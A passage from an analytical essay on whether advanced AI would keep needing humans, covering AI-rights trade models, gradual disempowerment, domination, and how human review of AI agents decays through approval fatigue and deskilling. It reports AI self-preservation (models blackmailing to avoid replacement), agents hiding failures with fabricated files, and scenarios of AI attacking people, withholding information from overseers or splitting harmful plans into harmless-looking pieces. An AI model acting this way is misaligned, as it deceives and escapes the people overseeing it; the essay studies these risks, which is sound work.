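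This calculation counts a gain in the distant future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that's true only when the discount is small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the total from trading can never exceed 3,000, and attacking is better. For trading to be better, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per trade. That might be realistic if there are billions of contracts, as they expect, because very little time would pass between trades.

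The model also assumes that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have reason to attack just before it, and then to attack even earlier to strike before the other. An AI that could predict when robots would replace its last human workers would know roughly when trade would end.

Even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different game, in which peace is possible only if the AI expects to do worse by confronting humans than by remaining under their control.

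War also destroys things that both sides want. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would ruin 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gave each a little more than that. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would ruin only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting. Peace would still be better for both, but people would end up with only 5% to 7% of the resources.

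Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea, but in both cases neither group could have replaced the other with something cheaper, and the main worry about AI is that it could replace humans that way.

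A reader of an online post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that it depends on whether people keep an advantage at producing something. In the article, they accept that an AI could use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needs to trade, and then win a war it might earlier have lost. To make this less likely, they would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They still think the rights they propose would do more good than harm, because in their model an AI of moderate power attacks immediately if it has no rights.

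### Bees, cleaner fish and horses

Some weak species live safely alongside much stronger ones. Salib and Goldstein mention cleaner fish, which swim into the mouths of predators to eat the debris on their teeth. A predator that swallowed the cleaner would gain a small meal but lose the cleaning. Beekeepers are far more intelligent than bees, but they provide hives and treat colonies for disease because bees make honey and pollinate crops more cheaply than any machine.

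These arrangements have lasted because the stronger party has nothing better to use. A predatory fish can't invent a tool to clean its teeth. After people invented cars and tractors, however, they stopped keeping most of their horses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the horse comparison in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The surviving horses were still useful or belonged to people who loved them. A fall of 80% would leave about 1.6 billion of today's eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to fare worse under AI than horses did under people, since people would have kept even fewer real horses if artificial ones had been cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

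Horses had a comparative advantage too, since a horse gives up very little by pulling a cart. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains why this didn't save them. In Ricardo's theory, both parties do at least as well by trading as they would on their own. That helps only those who own themselves and can choose to be left alone, and horses met neither condition. In a later review of the paper, its author added that nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work.

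The history of European colonies supports both sides of this argument, since colonists traded with Native Americans for centuries but also took most of their land. Yudkowsky's explanation, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, is that people's labour is not necessarily worth more than the land they live on. An AI that wanted land or sunlight could take people's space instead of trading with them, and the theory of comparative advantage doesn't show which would benefit it more.

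Salib and Goldstein could answer that this is why they want AI systems and people to have enforceable rights, so that anyone who takes what belongs to someone else ends up worse off than if they had bought it. The disagreement is then about whether courts and police could still enforce those rights against an AI much more capable than they are. Salib and Goldstein agree that enforcement would fail if the AI could win a war quickly while losing almost nothing, but they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to do that.

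Another hope is that people would remain good partners because they think differently from machines. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that wanted varied advice could design other AI minds that differ from one another far more than people do and use less energy.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* also argues that an AI with some use for people might still not treat them well. Its example is an AI whose goal is symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could make more symmetrical objects out of the same atoms. If that goal required human bodies, the AI could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible. People have treated chickens in much this way. Farmers wanted eggs and meat, so they put hens in cramped cages and bred birds with breasts so heavy that some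 can't walk.

The argument is strongest for an AI with very advanced technology and plenty of time. An AI in 2026 can't design and build a better inspector from spare atoms, and the machine it could buy may be slower than a person. Replacing the person also carries a switching cost, x in the retention condition. So the horse comparison is a better guide to how dependence on people might end than to how soon it might happen.

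### Affection, curiosity and people as data

Horse lovers kept some horses they didn't need. An AI might likewise keep people because it cared about them. Caring would be a much more lasting reason than usefulness, because if the AI's goal includes the wellbeing of a particular person, a robot that does her job faster is no substitute for her.

Even slight affection might be enough. Paul Christiano has suggested that a superintelligent AI could care about people a little, and sparing them might take only a tiny fraction of its resources. Yudkowsky replies that being able to spare them easily isn't a reason to do it. He calculates that the Earth receives about 0.00000005% of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone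 who wants it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would protect us just because doing so would take few of its resources. It doesn't rule out Christiano's suggestion, because rich people do spend small sums on things they care about slightly. The dispute is about whether training would make an AI care about us at all, and in the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that's unlikely if companies race to build superintelligence, while others hope that an AI trained on human writing would pick up some human kindness.

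Curiosity is a weaker reason for an AI to keep a human helper. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI with a taste for simple explanations would love humans for finding them, and Elon Musk's company xAI, which hoped that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value people. They answer in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI might learn about the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without feeling determined. If it did want interesting minds, it could build some that interested it more than humans do. If people were the most fascinating things it could find, it might experiment on them.

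Curiosity about people in general gives an AI no reason to keep everyone or to leave anyone free. A biologist fascinated by mice may keep a few hundred and decide what each one eats.

A person can also be a source of data, whether or not the AI finds her interesting. The AI might want records of how people speak, move and make decisions, or of what happened on Earth. But once its records are good enough, it may no longer need the person. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI interested in history could store descriptions of people in a file. *Against Coercion* (2026) mentions a more elaborate idea from the AI safety literature, in which an AI replaces civilisation with a digital copy. The copy would supply whatever the AI might need from people, while using fewer resources and posing less danger.

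A living person has an advantage over a file because she can react to something new. That may not keep her valuable if a simulation could predict her reactions well enough, and the data she supplies would help improve the simulation.

Moral concern is a more lasting reason to spare people. An AI that thinks harming people is wrong has a reason to spare even those who are useless to it, who don't interest it and whose details it already has on file. Yudkowsky and Soares use farm animals to show how much this matters. Hens get better conditions when some people with influence care about the hens themselves, because wanting cheaper eggs gives nobody a reason to give them more space.

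However, an AI that felt affection or moral concern for people might not give them a say. Most dog owners love their dogs and still decide when to take them to the vet. An AI that cared about someone's welfare might overrule her for her own good, unless it also cared about her right to decide.

### Does an AI have one overriding goal?

People who predict that AI would get rid of humans often imagine a system that scores every option on a single scale, as the retention condition does. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this describes both animals and language models poorly.

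Living things have to keep themselves going, and evolution has given them many partly separate mechanisms for doing it, such as pain, thirst and disgust. No animal adds these up into one score. A language model doesn't have to keep itself going. Developers select it for being useful, its goals come from its users, and it would stop if the power failed. Heylighen thinks the desire to dominate comes from competition between evolved creatures, so he sees no reason to expect it in a language model. He thinks a model is more likely to have the opposite fault, flattering users and encouraging their delusions.

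Heylighen also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A language model learns by predicting human writing, so it picks up people's values along with their knowledge. It will probably complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", because writers usually do.

Heylighen's remaining argument is that an intelligent system needs values to decide what deserves attention, because it can't examine every possibility. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. No computer could examine them all, and real life has far more possibilities than chess. He concludes that an AI with one simple goal and no other values couldn't work out how to pursue it in the real world, so it wouldn't arrive at the intermediate aims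 that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

The argument about computation seems to rule out strong chess programs too, yet these beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they only need to find better moves than their opponents. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot could work out that it should stay switched on without comparing every possible future. Heylighen himself gives an example of a harmful intermediate step, in which an AI tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to train models not to do such things, but the incentive could still exist.

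Anthropic reported in June 2025 that, in simulated companies, models from several developers sometimes used blackmail or other harmful acts to avoid being replaced. The scenarios were highly artificial, with fictional people and few harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal, so they show that models of that time could behave this way but not how often they would in real use.

Heylighen is more persuasive about the single scale. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described pursuing a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits. A shop's AI might try to keep the shelves reasonably full, the accounts in order and the staff content. While all three were fine, it would have no reason to replace its employee with a 2% cheaper robot, whereas a strict profit maximiser would order the robot. So an AI with many modest aims could keep people much longer than the retention condition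 suggests. But it would still have reason to work around an employee who kept blocking the orders needed to fill the shelves.

### What a helper costs

An AI can have reasons to stop using a person even if it doesn't dislike people. In the first row of the table of reports and inspections, the person's hour was worth five reports, and her upkeep took two. We can add other invented losses to those two reports.

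If she does one inspection every two hours and misses a fault in 4% of them, and the AI loses 50 reports for each missed fault, then her mistakes lose it another report an hour on average. If it also spends 36 seconds an hour explaining things to her and waiting for answers, it loses one more. She is still worth keeping, but the AI gains only one report an hour by keeping her.

The faster the AI works, the less it gets done because of a given delay. If it could write 1,000 reports an hour, the same 36 seconds would mean ten fewer reports. A person's mistakes can also make the AI's work worse. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a person playing with a chess program now does better than the person alone but worse than the program alone, and doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. When the machine is usually right, a person who changes its answers will often change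 correct ones.

Finally, she might report the AI to someone or switch it off. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each hour that she stops its work for 40 hours. It would lose 4,000 reports, so the expected loss is four an hour. The AI would now do better without her by three reports an hour.

Dismissing her might not remove this danger, because she would leave with what she knows and have less reason to keep it secret. Violence would be riskier still. As Salib and Goldstein observe, an AI that killed a single chief executive to avoid being shut down would face a much larger group of people trying to stop it. An AI that still had a use for the inspector might therefore find it safer to keep her but limit what she sees, for example by letting her check the boilers but not the accounts.

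People could also try to make themselves less threatening. *Against Coercion* argues that an AI's main reason to take over would be that humans can turn it off. It proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own the computers and model weights they need to exist, so that they would have little to gain from a destructive war. This would lower r, the risk that a helper poses to the AI, and might make people safer from attack as long as the AI behaved well. But it would work partly by taking away people's means of stopping the AI, so they might have no remedy if it behaved badly.

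*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law doesn't force this choice. Courts already balance people's rights against public safety, and the state can take away someone's liberty or property after a fair procedure. In the same way, an AI could have rights and still be shut down if it became dangerous. A well-behaved AI would then have less to fear from its overseer than if its owner could delete it at any time. A fair procedure normally includes advance notice, which would be a problem if the AI were dangerous, but in emergencies the law sometimes lets officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

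## Whether being needed gives the helper power

If the shop's AI would lose money without its employee, she might expect some say in what it does. She could refuse to carry in the cheap heater with the doubtful safety record, and the AI would have to give up the heater or find someone else to carry it. Her chances of keeping the heater out depend much more on how quickly the AI could find someone else than on how valuable she is.

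A helper's usefulness is what her work contributes to the AI's goal. Her bargaining power is what she can obtain by threatening to withhold that work. A porter may do essential work and still have no bargaining power if ten other porters are waiting to replace him. A helper has authority if other people recognise her right to decide and will enforce her decisions. A fire inspector adds nothing to a shop's sales and has no help to withhold, but she can close the shop because the police and the courts will back her up.

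### Two days or three years

Suppose the shop earns $600 a day after paying for its stock, and $200 of that goes to the employee. The shop can't open without somebody behind the counter, so each day she stays away costs the AI $400, net of her wages. Over a year of 250 working days, she brings in $100,000 more than the AI pays her.

If she quits, an agency can send an equally good replacement after two days, for the same wage and a one-off fee of $300. Losing her would cost the AI $800 in trade and $300 in fees, so it has no reason to pay her more than $1,100 to stay. She also can't collect that sum every month, because the AI could pay her once and then book an agency worker in advance. Her next threat to quit could then get her at most $300, the agency's fee.

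In general, the most a helper can get is the margin by which the retention condition holds, (b + x) − (c + r), because a larger demand would make it better to replace her. Here the agency worker costs the same as the employee, so b and c cancel out. If we ignore risk, r, the most the employee can get is the switching cost, x, which is the $1,100.

Even this gives her a little influence. If she objects to the cheap heater, which would save the AI $80, the AI does better to drop the heater than to lose her. But if she objects to a plan that would earn it $5,000, it does better to replace her. An employee with authority, whose vetoes the shop's owner always enforced, could block either plan.

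Now suppose that everyone who could work in such a shop refuses together, and that no robot will be able to do the job for three years. The AI would lose $400 a day for 750 working days, or $300,000 per shop. That is about 270 times what one employee's refusal would cost it, even though the workers are no better at their jobs than before.

That figure falls as the robots get closer. After two years it is $100,000, and with a week to go it is $2,000. The workers could use their bargaining power early on to get something that lasts longer than a pay rise, such as shares in the business or a law that requires a person's approval for large purchases. Such a law would help them in the fourth year only if somebody still enforced it when they could no longer strike.

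A high price can also make an inferior substitute worth using. In the earlier example of a worker who loads parts for $30 an hour, a slow robot could produce the same output for $50. If all the loaders acted together, they could raise their pay to about $50, but above that the slow robots would be cheaper.

### What a threat to refuse requires

A worker can bargain over pay without knowing what her work is for, as long as she has some idea how much the AI would lose without her. But to stop a harmful plan, she has to know that the plan exists and that her work contributes to it. The resident who photographs the river for a climate-risk agent knows neither. An AI could also divide a job into pieces that look harmless. One person might order the heater, another collect it and a third plug it in, without any of them seeing the safety report.

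Workers also have to act together, because the AI may need only one person to say yes. On the marketplace RentAHuman, a typical job drew 29 applicants. If 29 people decided independently and each was 95% likely to refuse, there would still be a 77% chance that at least one accepted.

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but as *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* observes, they were too poor, illiterate and scattered to organise and use this as leverage. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual leverage because it brought large numbers of them together in cities, in businesses the economy depended on, where they could form unions and strike.

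Workers who lose their jobs to AI may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that many are highly skilled professionals, and mentions the American screenwriters who in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to defend those companies, so workers would not all be on the same side.

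Finally, people must be able to afford to refuse. Suppose each shop worker has $3,000 in savings and needs $100 per working day to live. She can hold out for 30 working days, during which the AI loses $12,000. If it can survive that loss, it has little reason to offer her more, because it can wait. Although she and her colleagues can't be replaced for three years, their savings limit them to 4% of the $300,000. A strike fund that paid their living costs would remove this limit.

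### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests fairly reliably only because they needed people to take part. AI could remove that need by being a better or cheaper choice for one job after another, even if no system deliberately seeks power.

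If a finance minister spends $100,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $150,000 in taxes from the educated worker, she has a reason to build schools even if she dislikes children. If AI does the work instead, the extra taxes disappear, and the schools stay open only if voters can insist on them or the minister cares about education for its own sake.

As Jedlička summarises the scenario, people lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI-generated material changes the culture, and AI comes to run an efficient state in which citizens have no real say. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls the argument about culture especially good. Until now, a culture that left people unable to work would have had trouble surviving, but with AI to do the work, a culture could be very bad for people and still last.

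Oil-rich states seem to be a test of the argument, because a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Many of these states are authoritarian, as the argument would predict. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, lists Norway among the cases for researchers to study. Norway may show that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least where citizens already have authority when the new wealth arrives.

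### Why rulers shared power

Davidson and colleagues make a related argument about force in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing or keeping control of a country has required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires somebody who sets out to take power.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews historical research on why elites gave other people the vote. Most laws on universal suffrage in Europe came around the time of major wars, when states needed large armies of willing citizens and higher taxes to pay for them. This fits the idea that helpers have power when they can't be replaced quickly, since a ruler at war needs soldiers at once.

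The need for educated workers is another possible reason, though von Knebel notes that education took decades to pay off and that individual factory owners gained little from it. He finds less support for the idea that rulers gave way because they feared a revolt. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed the help of NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

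He may be too quick to play down revolt. His review focuses on reforms that rulers started or helped along, so it leaves out revolutions. He also cites research that explains the extension of the vote in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an attempt to prevent unrest. And rebels don't have to be able to win, because even a failed revolt can do a ruler great harm.

People often kept the vote after the wars ended. Von Knebel thinks democracies lasted partly because they did well, and cites an estimate that becoming democratic raises a country's income per person by about 20%. If much of that advantage comes from educated and willing citizens, AI could reduce it. He also expects automated armies and cheaper surveillance to help dictators.

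### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone, because somebody owns the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from many copies could drive wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. A small group of owners, executives and officials would then become extremely powerful.

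Its author guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that does what its users want. The few dozen people in charge could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response.

The follow-up post's author doubts that property rights will hold by default, and complains that existing models tend to assume they will. In a podcast episode that Robert Wilbin posted, David Duvenaud, another author of the original paper, gives the example of England's aristocrats, who owned the land and had all the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Many of them stayed rich, though, so the example is better evidence for a loss of influence than for ruin. The shop's employee owns no robots and loses her bargaining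 power whichever side is right.

Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI. That seems true for the owners. But people who live by their work lose bargaining power as they wait, because workers who could demand $300,000 at the start can demand only $100,000 two years later. Perhaps each person could have an AI representative to look after their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this would help but would not fully solve the problem, because purely economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. If the culture around someone had changed what she wanted, a representative that faithfully pursued her wishes would not protect her.

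Jedlička mainly objects that the scenario treats people as passive. Major changes in technology have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, such as when the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolution, so this dispute depends on whether rulers would still need soldiers who can refuse to shoot.

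### Authority that is too costly to use

People can also keep their authority but lose the power to use it. Duvenaud's other example is the king who begins with absolute power and ends up as a figurehead. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes a possible future in which citizens still vote and officials still hold office, but nobody has the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions.

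Dependence on the AI can have the same effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that has the legal right and physical access to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. Suppose the shop's owner can switch off the AI at any time but would lose $400 a day for the 20 days it would take to find a human manager. Switching it off would cost $8,000, so the owner has a financial reason to tolerate any fault that costs less. If a manager who already knew the suppliers could take over in two days, the cost would fall to $800. A business can make a quick takeover possible by keeping people who know the work and practising the handover.

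### Is kind treatment enough?

An AI might also treat people well without needing anything from them. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that being kept this way would be a disaster for human freedom even if the AI were kind.

He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests and opinions. The stronger party dominates even if it never uses this power. A dog that is allowed to run all over the house is still dominated, because its owner could stop it at any time.

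Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can resist it. A kind AI's power could therefore be arbitrary even if it interfered only for people's own good. Citizens can argue with a government and, as a last resort, overthrow it. If people couldn't stop a superintelligent AI, they would depend on its goodwill even if it consulted everyone before it acted.

Sparrow applies this even to an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and warns that fixing its motives would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

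*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, argues that decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. It says humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to let a well-meaning and more capable AI decide. It suggests that keeping humans in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

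Suppose one employee gets 30 days' holiday a year because her AI manager is generous, while another gets 25 days under a contract that a court will enforce. If only treatment matters, the first is better off as long as the AI stays generous. But if there is a 5% chance each year that it permanently cancels all her holiday, then after four years her expected holiday is about 24 days a year. So even someone who cares only about good treatment has a reason to want the contract, unless they are very sure the AI will stay generous.

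The two views conflict only when the AI's kindness is certain. Sparrow would still say that the first employee is unfree, and some people would happily accept that for five more days at the beach. He allows that it might sometimes be right to accept such a position, so domination is better understood as a serious objection than an absolute one. The comparison with a ten-year-old also leaves out that a court can step in if parents abuse their power over a child, and that the child grows up.

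Sparrow's question is more useful for human oversight, whatever we think about happiness. An overseer has to be able to contest an AI's decision and make the AI change it, and being treated well doesn't give her that ability. His argument applies to an AI that nobody can stop, so the shop's AI doesn't dominate its employee in that way while the owner can overrule it. The owner might still dominate the employee.

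### What each kind of dependence gives the helper

The table assumes that the helper has no separate authority, such as an owner who will enforce her vetoes.

| Why the AI keeps her | What she sees | What her refusal achieves | What ends the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | The place and the equipment, but often not the purpose | It stops the job until another person or a machine can do it | A machine that does the same work for less |
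| Legal standing | The document, and the records behind it if the law gives her access | It blocks the deal or filing until somebody else signs | A change in the law, or a way around it |
| Information | The question, and as much of the plan as the AI needs to explain | It leaves the AI to guess or ask elsewhere; a "no" stops the plan only if the AI gains by deferring to her | Enough confidence on the AI's part, or another source |
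| Trade | The price and the terms | It costs the AI what it would have gained from the exchange | Upkeep that costs more than her work is worth, or an AI that can take what it wants by force |
| Affection | Whatever the AI chooses to show her | It may upset the AI but withholds nothing else it needs | A change in what the AI cares about |

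## How a reviewer's approval becomes routine

Suppose the shop's owner gives the employee a real veto over purchases and enforces it every time, so she has authority that most helpers lack. She can still end up approving almost everything the AI proposes, even if nobody takes the veto away and she never decides to stop caring.

At first, the AI places five orders an hour, and the reviewer spends three minutes checking each one. She compares the price with last month's, looks in the stock room and sometimes phones the supplier. This takes a quarter of her time, and she catches most of the bad orders. Then the shop does well, so the owner opens 19 more shops with the same AI and sends all their orders to her.

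### 36 seconds per order

Twenty shops place 100 orders an hour, which leaves her 36 seconds for each. A proper check still takes three minutes. She can check 20 orders an hour and let the other 80 through unread, or she can glance at all 100. If she picks her 20 at random, about four bad orders in five will get past her. She would catch more by picking the suspicious ones, but she would have to spot them at a glance.

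Rejecting an order makes more work for the reviewer, who would be finished with it if she approved it. Say she sends back a 40-line order because one price is wrong. The AI may change other lines while correcting that one, so she has to read all 40 again when the order returns.

Software developers who supervise AI agents have the same problem. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so the group may not be typical. Some said they had to review an agent's code again after every correction, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. One said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

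The requests also interrupt other work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this meant users had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. For instance, deleting a file may be fine only if the agent has already copied it.

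### Reading the AI's own account

The employee soon starts to rely on the line the AI writes at the top of each order. "Replacement heater for shop 12, 30% under budget, arrives Thursday" takes a few seconds to read and is accurate, but it leaves out the heater's doubtful safety record. She could check the manufacturer's page, but three more orders would arrive while she read it.

Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had made a similar change. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, because checking a plan is much easier than checking code. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. Another skimmed the agent's reasons and its summary of the changes, and was satisfied if the work matched them. This comparison can show that the agent's work agrees with its explanation, but both could be wrong.

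Explanations are sometimes wrong. One developer estimated that the agent was mistaken about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't open.

Anthropic took this problem into account when it built auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of a human reviewer, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's commentary, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. When the company tried also showing it the commentary and the results of earlier commands, the checker became worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised.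 The employee, by contrast, reads the commentary and skips the order.

As another shortcut, the developers relied heavily on tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check the results. A passing test is better evidence than the agent's summary because it depends on what the code does, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for. An automatic check at the shop for prices more than 20% above normal would catch overpriced tea but let the cheap heater through.

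One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps when the agents make different mistakes. If both learned from much the same material, they may make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. The employee's reliance on summaries is just as understandable, and on most days it does no harm.

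### Attention and automation bias

Suppose one order in 500 would do serious harm. At 100 orders an hour, that is one every five hours, and a reviewer who approved every order without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time. The reviewer learns from experience, correctly, that the AI is reliable. She may also conclude that checking achieves very little, and she gets hardly any evidence to the contrary. A faulty heater may work for two winters before it starts a fire, and by then nobody will connect the fire with the 36 seconds she spent reviewing the order.

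Automation bias can affect the reviewer even when she does check. She may notice that a price seems high, see the AI's note that it is "in line with the market", and drop a correct objection. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish this from anchoring, in which seeing the AI's recommendation before she has formed her own view makes her more likely to agree with it. Complacency means that she stops checking because the AI is usually right.

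They also point out that people handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. The employee would have to make that switch for one order in 500, without knowing in advance which one.

Reviewers find it harder to resist the AI's suggestions when the work is unfamiliar. One developer in the interviews had to trust the agent about a software library they had never used. Another reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and then released it. The developer said the lines "looked legit," but reading every line gives little protection if the reviewer can't recognize a mistake.

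The best figures on how often people approve requests come from Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of its permission requests by one count and 97% by a later one. Anthropic linked the 93% figure to "approval fatigue". These figures alone don't show that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had an outside research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

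There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The company was arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were working in a test environment where a mistake wouldn't ruin their own projects. People guarding their own files might do better, though people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The drop during a session may partly reflect who was still being tested by then, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even 17% is a very low rate for a command that was supposed to look dangerous.

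If the employee did as well as these testers, she would face about 1.6 harmful orders in an eight-hour day. If she caught 17% of them, she would stop one about every four days. If she caught 5%, she would stop one every two and a half working weeks, and the owner would still be paying for a full-time reviewer.

In the same company's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often and cover more. But a developer can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

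By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many of its customers. It had earlier acknowledged that auto mode's checker missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and it had called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

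### Skills that go unused

Before the other shops opened, the employee sometimes ordered the tea herself and knew what it should cost. After two years of approving orders, she may no longer know whether $38 is a good price for a case. She would then miss a bad order even if she had an hour to read it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her point, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is happening, which leaves them least able to step in when it matters most. Ironically, people are kept for the rare, difficult cases, which require the most practice.

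Medicine offers some of the most direct evidence. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

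The study used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower for the later patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or other differences between the patients could still explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, though these are rare enough that a small study could easily miss a difference.

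A later trial in Norway, which shares an author with the Polish study, found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not the growth was an adenoma, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

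| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
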